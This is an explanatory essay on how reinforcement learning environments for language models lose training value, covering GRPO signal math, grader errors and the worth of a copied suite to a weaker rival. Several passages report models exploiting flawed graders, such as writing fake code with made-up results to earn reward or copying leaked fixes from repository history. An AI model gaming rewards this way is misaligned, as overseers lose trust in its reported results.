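# How long reinforcement learning environments stay useful as models learn to solve them

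## What a training environment is and how it wears out

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt something, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models used it early on to fit a model's answers to human preferences. They later used it to make models more capable, starting with mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. They have since extended it to spreadsheets, business software and long stretches of computer work. Training a model on such work requires environments. An environment consists of the tools, files and any simulated software a model works with during training, and the rules that determine what each action does. A task is one instruction within an environment, together with a grader, which is the program, test set or judging model that scores the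 attempt. A suite is a developer's whole collection of environments and tasks.

In practice, people use the word "environment" more loosely. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that some mean a single software container with one task in it, while others mean a whole collection of containers.

A suite of tasks wears out as a model learns to solve them. The model may fail a task most of the time at the start of a training run and solve it every time by the end. After that, the model can learn almost nothing from the task, even though the task itself hasn't changed.

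### One bug, eight attempts

A typical task might start with a bug in an open-source calendar library that crashes when a user asks for the date one year after 29 February. The project's history holds both the bug report and the programmer's fix. To make the task, a developer copies the repository (the project's code and its history) as it stood just before the fix and packs it into a container, a sealed bundle of software that starts up the same way every time. The model receives the bug report and tools for running commands and editing files, but it does not see the tests that will decide its score. Once it submits a repair, the grader runs those tests. The score is one if the test that used to crash now passes and the tests that passed before still pass, and zero otherwise.

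Poolside, a company that builds coding models, makes tasks this way. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from a commit (one recorded change to a project). The pipeline takes the problem statement, the code and the hidden tests from the commit, and keeps the programmer's change as a reference solution. It rejects any task where the reference solution fails the tests or an empty solution passes them. After further quality filters, about 236,000 commits yielded 30,000 to 60,000 tasks. This scale is not unusual. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on another model trained partly on repository bugs, mentions a store of more than 20,000 ready-made container images.

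Suppose the model tries to fix the calendar bug eight times and succeeds three times. The model at that step of training is called the policy, each complete attempt is a rollout, and the eight rollouts form a group. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that succeed, which here is 37.5%.

A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against the average of its group. Here the average is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above it and each failure is 0.375 below. The update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the three successes and less likely to repeat what it did in the five failures. Perhaps the model began by reproducing the crash in the three successes and went straight to editing in the five failures. The update would then favor reproducing the crash first, even though nobody had labeled that step as useful.

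If all eight rollouts succeed, the average reward is one, every rollout matches it, and the rewards provide no basis for an update. The same is true if all eight fail, with an average of zero. The model learns nothing from either group under GRPO or any other method that learns only from differences within a group.

Unanimous groups are common. In the experiments in *Selective Rollout* (2026), about 40% of the rollouts in a training batch carried no signal because their groups were unanimous. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a setup very close to the calendar example, with 64 repository tasks per training step and eight rollouts on each. In their ordinary training runs, only about 26 of the 64 groups were usable for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and about 31 for a model with 32 billion. More than half of the attempts,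 each a long session of reading and editing code, were therefore wasted.

Every attempt in a group can succeed even if the model has not mastered the task. A policy that solves the calendar bug nine times in ten will still solve it in all eight attempts in about 43% of groups. A task is saturated when its underlying pass rate is close to 100%.

### Choosing tasks by pass rate

Since rollouts take up most of the computing time, developers try to avoid running them on tasks that the model will solve on every attempt or fail on every attempt. Difficulty filtering means removing tasks whose pass rate is too high or too low, either before or during training. Before training, Poolside sorted tasks by how often the starting version of its model had solved them, dropped those it always or never solved, and sampled the rest in proportion to their failure rate, so that harder tasks came up more often.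 Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, filtered during training, removing tasks once the model always solved them or kept failing them. A task's useful band is the range of pass rates within which a developer keeps it, and developers set different limits for this range.

A curriculum sets the order in which a model trains on tasks. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a survey of environments, says curricula usually arrange tasks by difficulty and raise the complexity as training goes on. Filtering and curricula both rely on pass rates, and a pass rate is always specific to a particular model at a particular moment, with particular tools and time limits. *FADE* (2026), which proposes a method for scheduling tasks, reflects this in its notation by indexing every pass rate by task and training step. Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed calibration becomes outdated because the model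 keeps improving.

The figure also depends on which model makes the attempts. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built 5,545 coding tasks in *CodeMidas* to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, and kept only tasks on which a frontier model had succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. This screening shows that a task is feasible but not trivial for the frontier model. Only a weaker model's own attempts can show how difficult the task is for that model.

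Another reason Ye and colleagues threw out the unanimous tasks is that unanimous results are ambiguous. Eight failures can mean a hard bug or a bug report that omits something the tests require, while eight successes can mean an easy bug or tests so weak that almost anything passes. With the same training settings, 3,000 filtered tasks produced a better model than roughly 8,000 unfiltered ones on all three evaluations they compared. But the unfiltered set had skipped several kinds of cleaning, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing tasks by pass rate.

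### What a suite contains

The calendar task fits in one folder. A working suite has more parts, and they can age at different speeds.

- Tasks. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of an open training library, shows one common layout: a folder holding the instruction, a settings file with the correct answer and a difficulty label, a recipe for building the container, and the tests that write the reward.
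- Simulated software. A repository bug needs little of it. Office work needs an imitation of the product, and Barber and Denain give clones of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal as examples. One such clone can carry hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often carries just one.
- Graders. Running tests is only one method. Documentation from NVIDIA also lists matching an exact answer, comparing the final state of the software with the desired one, and asking a language model to judge.
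- Difficulty records. These are logs of how many rollouts succeeded on each task at each step. The scheduler in *FADE* works from such a log to estimate which tasks will give a mixed group next.
- Stored trajectories. A trajectory is the saved record of a rollout, with every command the model issued and everything the environment returned. The team behind *daVinci-Dev* (2026) had an existing model, GLM-4.6, make up to four rollouts per task, and kept failures as well as successes as training text.

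Trajectories can be used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model to imitate chosen examples. One good example is enough for this, whereas reinforcement learning needs some attempts to score better than others. Once the owner's model fixes the calendar bug eight times out of eight, the task gives that model no reinforcement signal, but the eight correct attempts can serve as demonstrations for another model. Poolside uses its tasks for both kinds of training, drawing demonstrations from a teacher model for fine-tuning and using the test suites as graders in reinforcement learning.

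### Three ways a suite loses value

Saturation is the most familiar way an environment wears out. The policy learns to solve the tasks, and the groups of rollouts become unanimous because every attempt succeeds. To test whether their training software was stable, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the same 160 repository tasks, all of which it could solve at least once in four tries. After about 200 passes through the pool, the model succeeded in roughly 96% of its rollouts. If the success rate were the same for every task, about four in five of their five-rollout groups would be unanimous. Developers rarely run dozens of passes over so small a pool, so we can infer little from this experiment about how quickly environments usually saturate. It does show that a pool can lose almost all its use for training one model even though its files haven't changed.

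A suite also loses value when the skill it teaches becomes easy to get elsewhere. *RLiD* (2026) provides an example from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A small model needed 11 to 14 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) of its own reinforcement learning to succeed in 80–86% of games. When it first imitated demonstrations from a trained teacher, it reached 99% or more on games it had not seen, and the reinforcement learning that followed took only 2.1 to 2.6 GPU-hours. That count excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is fair for a developer who can use an existing one.

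A smaller model can also transfer skill to a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a small model by reinforcement learning, then passed the improvement to a larger model in about four hours on eight processors. The larger model ended up better than when it was trained directly for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Neither experiment measured what buyers would pay for a suite. But if a public model already has the skill and other developers are allowed to train on its output, the tasks that first taught the skill are hard to sell at the old price.

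Environments also wear out through spoilage, which covers faulty graders, leaked answers and outdated software. Audits have found many faulty graders. Liu and colleagues began with 21,099 public repository tasks, of which 17,861 passed the customary check that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. They then had an AI agent write plausible but wrong fixes for these tasks, and on 5,351 of them (30%) a wrong fix passed all the tests. They kept 7,500 tasks, rewriting the bug report in 1,233 of those because the tests required behaviour that the report didn't mention. These counts depend partly on the agent's judgement, so they may not be exact. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a separate audit of two public coding collections with a similar result, in which between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

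The extent of the harm is less clear. Liu and colleagues worry that a model will find more of the loopholes as training leads it to try a wider range of fixes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested something close to this on short Python exercises. The reward going to wrong solutions stayed flat through training, and the model still improved. The harm may be greater on long agent tasks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports weaker results from 3,500 command-line environments drawn at random from an unfiltered collection. Some of these environments rewarded leaked answers, and others marked correct work as wrong.

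Leaks can be simple. If the container for the calendar bug still includes the project's later history, the model can look up the programmer's fix and copy it. Poolside found that all four public coding benchmarks it used allowed this kind of cheating, through leftover history or a web search for the solution.

A task can also stop working because the outside packages it relies on have changed since it was built, breaking the build or the tests. Poolside calls this dependency drift. One task it repaired relied on a web address that now refuses the request. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) lists nine repository tasks that would no longer run properly, including one whose outside data service had shut down and one whose testing tool had stopped accepting the old set-up. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes the same decay in many historical repositories. Most of these examples come from benchmarks,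 but developers build training tasks in the same way. Owners can slow the drift by installing packages from a frozen copy, as the system in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does, so that each installation gives identical files whatever happens to the originals.

Of these three causes, only saturation depends on whose model is being trained. One developer's model may fix the calendar bug eight times out of eight while a weaker model manages three, and for the weaker model the task is as good as new. A cheap source of demonstrations lowers the value of a suite for everyone who can use that source. A broken test is broken for every model that meets it. (A strong model may stumble on a loophole sooner, but the loophole is in the files either way.)

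### How fast, and for whom

This matters most when a developer with a weaker model (the rival) obtains a copy of a suite that another developer (the owner) built or bought. A suite's shelf life is how long it gives a particular model a worthwhile learning signal, so the same suite can have different shelf lives for the owner and the rival.

No known published study directly measures the value of a stolen suite of environments. The indirect evidence includes the mathematics of the learning signal and controlled experiments that train models of different strengths on tasks of known difficulty. It also includes accounts from developers and suppliers, and records of prices, resales and one breach in the market for environments.

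## How the learning signal fades as the pass rate rises

Suppose the policy fixes the calendar bug with probability p on each rollout, independently of the others. How much the policy can learn from the task with GRPO then depends on p and the number of rollouts in the group.

### From scores to an update

GRPO comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its attraction, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is that it does without a second model trained to predict scores, because the group's own average serves as the yardstick. Subtracting that average is the first of two steps. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the rollout's advantage:

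advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

With k passes among G rollouts, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k)) / G. Three passes in eight give 0.484, so each pass has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = 1.29 and each failure has −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. If all the rollouts pass or all fail, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Training software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero.

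As groups get larger, the standard deviation σ approaches √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that σ also scales the update. Each rollout has a direction in which changing the model's parameters makes that rollout more likely. GRPO averages these directions over the group, weighting each by its rollout's advantage, which is (G − k)/(Gσ) for each of the k passes and −k/(Gσ) for each of the G − k failures. The average is therefore σ times the difference between the passes' mean direction and the failures' mean direction. In a group of eight, this multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a seven-to-one split and zero when all rollouts pass or all fail.

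The result is exact for pass/fail scores at the first update after sampling. It leaves out two common additions, a cap on how far one update can move the model and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, points out that the drift penalty still acts on a group whose attempts all get the same score. The penalty only pulls the model back toward the reference and carries no information about the task.

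### How often a group is mixed

The chance that all G rollouts pass is p^G, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. Any other outcome is a mixed group, so

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* and note that it peaks at a pass rate of one half. It is roughly G × p for very hard tasks and, by symmetry, roughly G × (1 − p) for very easy ones. At a pass rate of 99%, about 8% of groups of eight are therefore mixed.

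The table gives the formula's results for groups of 8 and 64. Dividing the group size by the chance of a mixed group gives the average number of rollouts a developer must run to get one. The last column shows the average update over all groups, including unanimous ones. It uses Bay and Yearick's result and assumes that the difference between passes and failures stays the same size.

| Pass rate | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 | Rollouts per mixed group, G = 8 | Rollouts per mixed group, G = 64 | Average update at G = 8, relative to a 50% task |
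|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 54 | 88 | 11% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | 8 | 64 | 100% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% | 8 | 64 | 89% |
| 90% | 57% | over 99% | 14 | 64 | 45% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% | 24 | 66 | 25% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% | 104 | 135 | 6% |

The learning signal remains substantial until the pass rate is very high. A task that the model solves 70% of the time is almost as useful for training as one it solves half the time, and even at 90% the average update is nearly half its peak. Most of the remaining signal disappears as the pass rate rises from 90% to 99%.

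Larger groups postpone this. With groups of eight, every attempt passes in half the groups once the pass rate reaches about 92%. With groups of 64, that point comes at about 99%. A developer can therefore keep a task useful for longer by using larger groups, but going from eight to 64 takes eight times as many rollouts each time the task is used. Larger groups also don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a failure. At a pass rate of 99%, one attempt in a hundred fails regardless of group size, so both group sizes need more than a hundred rollouts on average to produce one group with both passes and failures. That may be tolerable for a maths question, but probably not for a repository bug, which has much longer rollouts.

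Larger groups do give a better estimate from each visit. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 50%, 36 at 90% and 69 at 95% for its average update to reach 95% of what an unlimited group would give. A single group size for the whole suite therefore uses too many rollouts on tasks with middling pass rates and too few on tasks with pass rates near 0% or 100%.

Whether a task is saturated therefore depends partly on the training budget. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained with groups of 16 attempts, so they counted a question as saturated if the model passed more than 15 times in 16. By that measure, 4,602 of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, were already saturated for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

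### Why a suite's average pass rate misleads

The formula applies to one task at a time. Xin sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths questions from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the average pass rate was about 25%. If every question had had that same pass rate, all eight answers would have received the same grade in 9–10% of the groups, but this happened in 65–67%. Most of the gap probably comes from mixing easy questions with hard ones, although Xin did not separate this from the effect of grader errors.

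A suite with an average pass rate of 50% could be full of ideal tasks, or it could be half saturated and half impossible. Bay and Yearick avoid this problem by applying the formula separately to each of 215,608 maths problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's recorded pass rate over 64 attempts at each. The formula predicts that 44% of groups of eight attempts will be all correct or all wrong, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. At a group size of 64 the figure was still 17%, partly because the model had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never.

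The impossible half may become solvable, even for the same model. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, gave a model with one billion parameters a set of school maths questions. With a bare instruction, the model passed 0.08% of the time, so all eight attempts would have failed in 99.4% of groups of eight. A run of 6,400 groups would have produced about 40 mixed ones. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, without changing the questions or the model's parameters, raised the pass rate to 18.3%. At that rate, the formula gives mixed groups 80% of the time.

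Bay and Yearick also simulated 6,000 tasks, each represented by a single adjustable number that only its own rollouts could change. As the simulated pass rates rose, the share of unanimous groups climbed toward 100%, closely following the formula. In a model this simple, the update rule also determines how quickly a task moves along the table. With large groups, going from 90% to 99% takes about 2.7 times as many steps as going from 50% to 90%. An easier task produces smaller updates, which would slow its further loss of signal. Real language models share their parameters across tasks, however, so training on other tasks can carry a pass rate to 99% after the task's own groups have mostly stopped providing a learning signal.

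### What the division does at the extremes

When only one rollout in eight fails, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by it roughly triples every advantage in the group. The failed rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for a failed rollout in an evenly split group. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the increase as nearly threefold for a group of eight and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128.

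Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, keeps nearly saturated tasks contributing to training for longer. With the division, a group split seven to one moves the model about two-thirds as far as an evenly split one. Without it, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ, and the group moves the model only 44% as far. Groups whose attempts all pass or all fail contribute nothing either way, so the division helps less as they become more common. On the 215,608 maths problems, if groups were very large, the division would raise the share of the total update that comes from tasks with pass rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In the simulation with groups of eight, that share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

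Developers disagree about whether the extra weight is desirable. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division because it favours very easy and very hard questions over those of medium difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that dropping it also reduces the weight on questions with a few correct answers among many wrong ones, and these may be worth learning from. The choice hardly mattered in Hou's runs. Four variants of the algorithm, some with the division and some without, ended between 49.7% and 53.7% accuracy, and the best variant's lead was about as large as the difference between two runs of the same variant.

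The mixed groups that remain near saturation also make the model look worse than it is. A group of eight with one failure has an average of 0.875, even if the true pass rate is 0.99. Before dividing by the standard deviation, each success is therefore 0.125 above average when it should be 0.01 above, and the failure is 0.875 below when it should be 0.99 below. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this bias has a consistent direction on very easy and very hard tasks. On easy tasks, successes get too much credit and failures too little blame. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. Subtracting the group average is unbiased across all groups, including unanimous ones, but it is biased across mixed groups, which are the only ones that lead to an update.

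### When the grader's mistakes catch up with the model's

When the model passes almost every time, even a good grader can wrongly reject about as many correct answers as the model makes real mistakes. Suppose the model fixes the calendar bug 99% of the time, and the grader wrongly fails 1% of correct fixes, perhaps because a test sometimes times out. In 10,000 attempts, the model makes 100 real mistakes and the grader rejects 99 of the 9,900 correct fixes, so about half of the 199 recorded failures are false. With the same grader and a true pass rate of 50%, there would be 5,000 real failures and 50 false ones, so only about 1% of recorded failures would be false.

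These errors also make the task look harder for the model than it is. The recorded pass rate falls from 99% to 98%, and the share of mixed groups of eight rises from 8% to 15%. If the grader wrongly failed 10% of correct fixes, the recorded pass rate could never rise above 90%. A difficulty filter with a cut-off above 90% would then keep the task in training even after the model had mastered it.

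Error rates of that size are common in maths. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based maths graders recognise on average only 86–93% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Test suites for code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. Near saturation, this would hide some of the few real failures left.

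The damage from grading errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. According to the survey's analysis, random errors multiply the average signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates. If the calendar grader's errors are random, that factor is 0.99, so the average signal shrinks by only 1%, even though half the recorded failures are false. Random false failures push the model in no consistent direction, so they cancel out over enough groups. But a saturated task yields few mixed groups to average over, and the division gives a lone false failure the same −2.65 as a lone real one.

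Experiments with random grading errors are mostly reassuring, but they don't test tasks with high pass rates well. Hou reversed 10% of the grader's verdicts at random, and in two runs the model kept 91% and 106% of the gain it made with a perfect grader. That model started at a pass rate of 18%, where real failures far outnumber false ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a sweep of error rates in which the average test score was higher. With 5% of wrong answers passing, raising the share of correct answers that failed from 5% to 50% only changed the peak score from 0.892 to 0.896. With both rates at 50%, which makes the verdicts random, the peak was 0.781. The sweep used a single random seed, and an average near 0.9 can still include many tasks that the model often fails, which may have supplied most of the learning.

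Patterned grading errors are more worrying. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately broken graders. When the grader failed correct answers written in a certain format, the model first stopped using the format and then learned arithmetic as usual, so the error mainly delayed learning. On a saturated task, the model has little arithmetic left to learn, so avoiding the format could be most of what it learns. Passing wrong answers did lasting harm. When the grader passed any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing fake code with made-up results, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader.

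It is also unclear whether graders become more or less accurate as tasks get easier for the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that wrongly failed 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest. At a true pass rate of 99%, even a 0.6% error rate would make more than a third of the recorded failures false. Xin cites contrary work in which stronger models wrote correct answers in more varied forms and rule-based graders rejected more of them. Xin also found that errors cluster within groups. If the grader rejects all eight answers in a group because they share a form, the model learns nothing from them, which is better than learning something false.

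### Graded scores and transferable skills

All of this assumes that a rollout either passes or fails. Suppose instead that the task is to make the calendar library faster, and that a correct program's score depends on its running speed. Eight correct programs will usually run at different speeds, so GRPO can still compare their scores. The task keeps its signal as long as some attempts find a faster method than others. A task with partial credit can still saturate. If the score is the share of tests passed, this happens once every attempt passes all of them.

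It can be harder to notice when a task with graded scores has stopped being useful. If all eight programs run within 1% of each other, the differences may be only timing noise, but dividing by the standard deviation would still stretch them into advantages as large as those from a real twofold difference in speed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this effect for noisy scores that lie close together, and reports that removing the division improved results when a learned model supplied the scores. A speed task could likewise keep producing updates long after it had stopped teaching the model anything, and counting unanimous groups would not reveal this.

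The calculation also leaves out what the model learns. Two tasks with pass rates of 50% get the same multiplier, but one may teach the model to reproduce a crash before editing, which helps with thousands of other bugs, while the other teaches a quirk of one library. These lessons differ in the direction of the update, which the pass rate doesn't measure. Nor does the pass rate measure what a saturated task can still teach. Kim and colleagues argue that the rare failures on such a task can still be instructive, but that ordinary sampling seldom reaches them. Training experiments are needed to determine whether the lessons from easy, moderate or hard tasks carry over to other work.

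## A simple model of what a copied suite is worth to a weaker rival

A task's pass rate shows how much the task can teach one model at one point in time. Comparing the owner with a weaker rival also requires estimating how pass rates rise as models improve and how far apart the two models are at a given time. The lag model below uses one curve for both. It is an original calculation meant as an illustration. No known published study has fitted it to a developer's training suite, and several of its assumptions are doubtful.

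### Ability, difficulty and time

Give each language model an ability, a, and each task a difficulty, d, on the same scale. Then

pass rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. The scale is in log-odds, so a pass rate of p corresponds to the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is −3.9 at 2%, zero at 50% and 0.85 at 70%. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7.

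This formula is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960 and comes from the study of exams. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted it to the results of 497 agents (language models combined with the software they act through) on 5,230 tasks. When they compared a random successful attempt with a random failed one, the fitted formula gave the successful attempt the higher probability of success 93.7% of the time. Part of that score comes from differences in ability between agents, since giving every task the same difficulty still scored 71.5%. *ZPD Detector* (2026) uses the same formula to pick training examples that match a model's current ability, which is close to its use here.

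Suppose a developer's model gains r units of ability a month, and the developer trains on a task while its pass rate is between 2% and 70%, limits that come from Barber and Denain's interviews. Going from 2% to 70% takes 4.7 units, so

shelf life = 4.7 / r months

At r = 0.4 a task lasts about 12 months, and at r = 1 it lasts just under five. Raising the upper limit to 90% widens the band to 6.1 units but extends the two shelf lives only to about 15 and six months.

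### A rival four months behind

Suppose the rival follows the same path as the owner, L months later. It enters and leaves each task's useful band L months after the owner does, and at any moment its ability is r × L below the owner's.

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gives a realistic value for L. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. This test is lenient, because the open model only had to score higher in 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher raises the gap to six months. The true gap may be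 larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading developers don't always release their best models.

With L = 4, the rival is 1.6 units behind if r = 0.4 and 4 units behind if r = 1. The table converts the owner's pass rate on a task into the rival's pass rate on the same day.

| Owner's pass rate | Rival's pass rate, r = 0.4 | Rival's pass rate, r = 1 |
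|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 32% | 4% |
| 90% | 65% | 14% |
| 99% | 95% | 64% |

When the owner retires a task at a 70% solve rate, the rival solves it about 32% of the time in the slower case (r = 0.4) and 4% in the faster one (r = 1). Both rates are inside the rival's useful band, and the rival has four months before it also reaches 70%. A task that the owner solves only 5% of the time is below the rival's 2% floor in both cases. The rival would have to improve for about seven weeks in the slower case, or three months in the faster one, before that task became useful to it.

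The tasks most useful to the rival can therefore be ones the owner already passes most of the time. Mixed groups are most common at a pass rate of 50%, which the rival reaches on tasks that the owner passes 83% of the time if r = 0.4, or 98% of the time if r = 1.

Faster progress means the rival needs more rollouts to learn from the retired tasks. With groups of eight rollouts, a task that the rival's model solves 32% of the time produces both successes and failures in 95% of groups, but a task it solves 4% of the time does so in only 28%. The rival would need about 28 rollouts for each useful group instead of about eight.

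The owner's archive of retired tasks is also valuable to a weaker rival. Suppose the owner adds the same number of tasks every month, each just hard enough to enter its band at 2%. At r = 0.4, the rival could immediately use about two-thirds of the tasks the owner is currently training on. At r = 1, it could use only about one in six. The tasks the owner retired in the previous four months exactly make up the shortfall, so a rival that also copied the archive would have as many usable tasks as the owner. If the owner guarded only its newest tasks, it would protect the ones this rival could least use at first.

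A copy also doesn't include tasks that the owner adds later. Its newest tasks would leave the rival's band about 16 months after the theft if r = 0.4, or nine months if r = 1. The same tasks would last the owner 12 months and five months, respectively.

The owner's difficulty records would help the rival find its starting point. If tasks kept the same order of difficulty for both models, the rival could skip every task that the owner's model passes less than 9% of the time (r = 0.4) or 53% of the time (r = 1). Without the records, the rival would have to run the tasks itself. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten attempts at each of 100 agent tasks would take about 100 million tokens (fragments of words) of input. Predicting difficulty without running the tasks used one twenty-fifth as many tokens but was much less reliable. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best predictions had a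 rank correlation with measured difficulty of 0.40, and 0.23 on benchmarks that the predictor had not seen. The records would be less useful the more the order of difficulty differed between models.

### When the newest tasks are worth more

The advantage of worn tasks depends on r × L, the distance between the two models. If the distance is close to zero, the rival is in nearly the same position as the owner and would want the newest tasks. Suppose the rival is two weeks behind and r = 0.4. A task the owner retires at 70% is at 66% for the rival, which will outgrow it in two weeks. A task at 5% for the owner is at 4% for the rival, which can start on it at once and keep using it for ten months.

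A stronger rival would have even less use for the old tasks. If it were two months ahead and improving at the same pace, it would pass the owner's newly retired tasks 84% of the time. It could also use some tasks that are still too hard for the owner, because a task the owner passes 1% of the time is one the rival would pass just over 2% of the time.

At the other extreme, if the distance is more than 4.7 units, even newly retired tasks are below the rival's floor. This happens at a lag of about five months if r = 1 and 12 months if r = 0.4. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. At a lag of seven months and r = 1, the rival's success rate on a newly retired task is 0.2%, and it needs more than two further months to rise above the floor. Until then, the rival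 could use only tasks that the owner had retired some time before, if the copy included them.

The date of the theft also matters. If a task is already in the rival's band when the owner retires it, the rival has L months of use left, minus one for each month that passes before the theft. A rival four months behind gets nothing from a task that the owner retired five months before the theft, because the rival's pass rate on it has already risen above 70%.

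### How far the assumptions hold

Nobody has published a measurement of r for training tasks. A rough range can be worked out from Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, who fitted a version of the formula in which each task also has a slope:

log-odds of passing = slope × (ability − difficulty)

In their results, each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human working time by 2.26. The length of task that the best models complete half the time doubles about every six months, so ability rises by about 0.14 units a month. Multiplying this rate by the slope converts it into log-odds and gives r. The slope was 1.10 for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and 3.92 for software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That makes r 0.16 for GDPval and 0.56 for the METR tasks, which correspond to shelf lives of 30 months and 8.5 months.

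The upper figure is probably too high for METR's tasks at that rate of progress. Liu and colleagues counted a METR task as solved if the model succeeded in at least half its trials, so a task with a 40% pass rate counted as failed and one with a 60% pass rate counted as solved. This makes the slope look steeper than it is.

But progress may have sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that frontier capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It also cites evidence that METR's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four. At four months, the range for r becomes 0.23 to 0.83. Doubling r halves the shelf life of every task and doubles the distance in capability that a lag of a given number of months represents.

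All these rates come from comparing successive models on benchmarks. A developer training directly on a task could raise its pass rate much faster, so r = 1 may be slow for tasks in heavy use. The rival's pace would also change once it started training on the stolen tasks. The faster it learned from them, the sooner they would leave its band, but raising the pass rate from 2% to 70% is a gain of 4.7 units at any speed, so the rival may still learn a lot from a task with a short shelf life. A rival that improved half as fast as the owner would take eight months, not four, to outgrow the tasks that the owner retires at r = 0.4.

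Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ability isn't a single number either. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a benchmark of repository bugs and worse on one that requires interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Even a narrower field such as planning may involve more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence for two distinct kinds of planning.

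The lag therefore depends on the skill. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. At r = 0.4, the rival would solve a newly retired cybersecurity task about 12% of the time if the lag were seven months, compared with 32% for a task in a field with a four-month lag. The lag also changes over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described the two months before its publication in August as a breakout period for open models.

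Krsteski and Meyer warn that a fitted difficulty can also reflect whether a task is feasible, how strict its grader is and whether models have seen it before. The lag model treats an impossible task, such as one whose tests reject every correct answer, as a very hard one, and wrongly predicts that the rival will eventually learn to solve it. A task that looks easy because the owner's model had memorised the answer may be much harder for the rival than you would expect from the table.

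### Improving without catching up

A copied suite can improve the rival's model without bringing it any closer to the owner's. Suppose both models improve at r = 0.4 units a month and the rival is four months behind, a distance of 1.6 units. If the copied tasks raise the rival's pace to 0.5 units a month for four months, its absolute gain is 0.4 units over where it would have been without them. If the owner continues at 0.4, the distance shrinks to 1.2 units, or three months. If the owner's newer tasks raise its own pace to 0.5 over the same period, the distance stays at 1.6 units despite the rival's gain.

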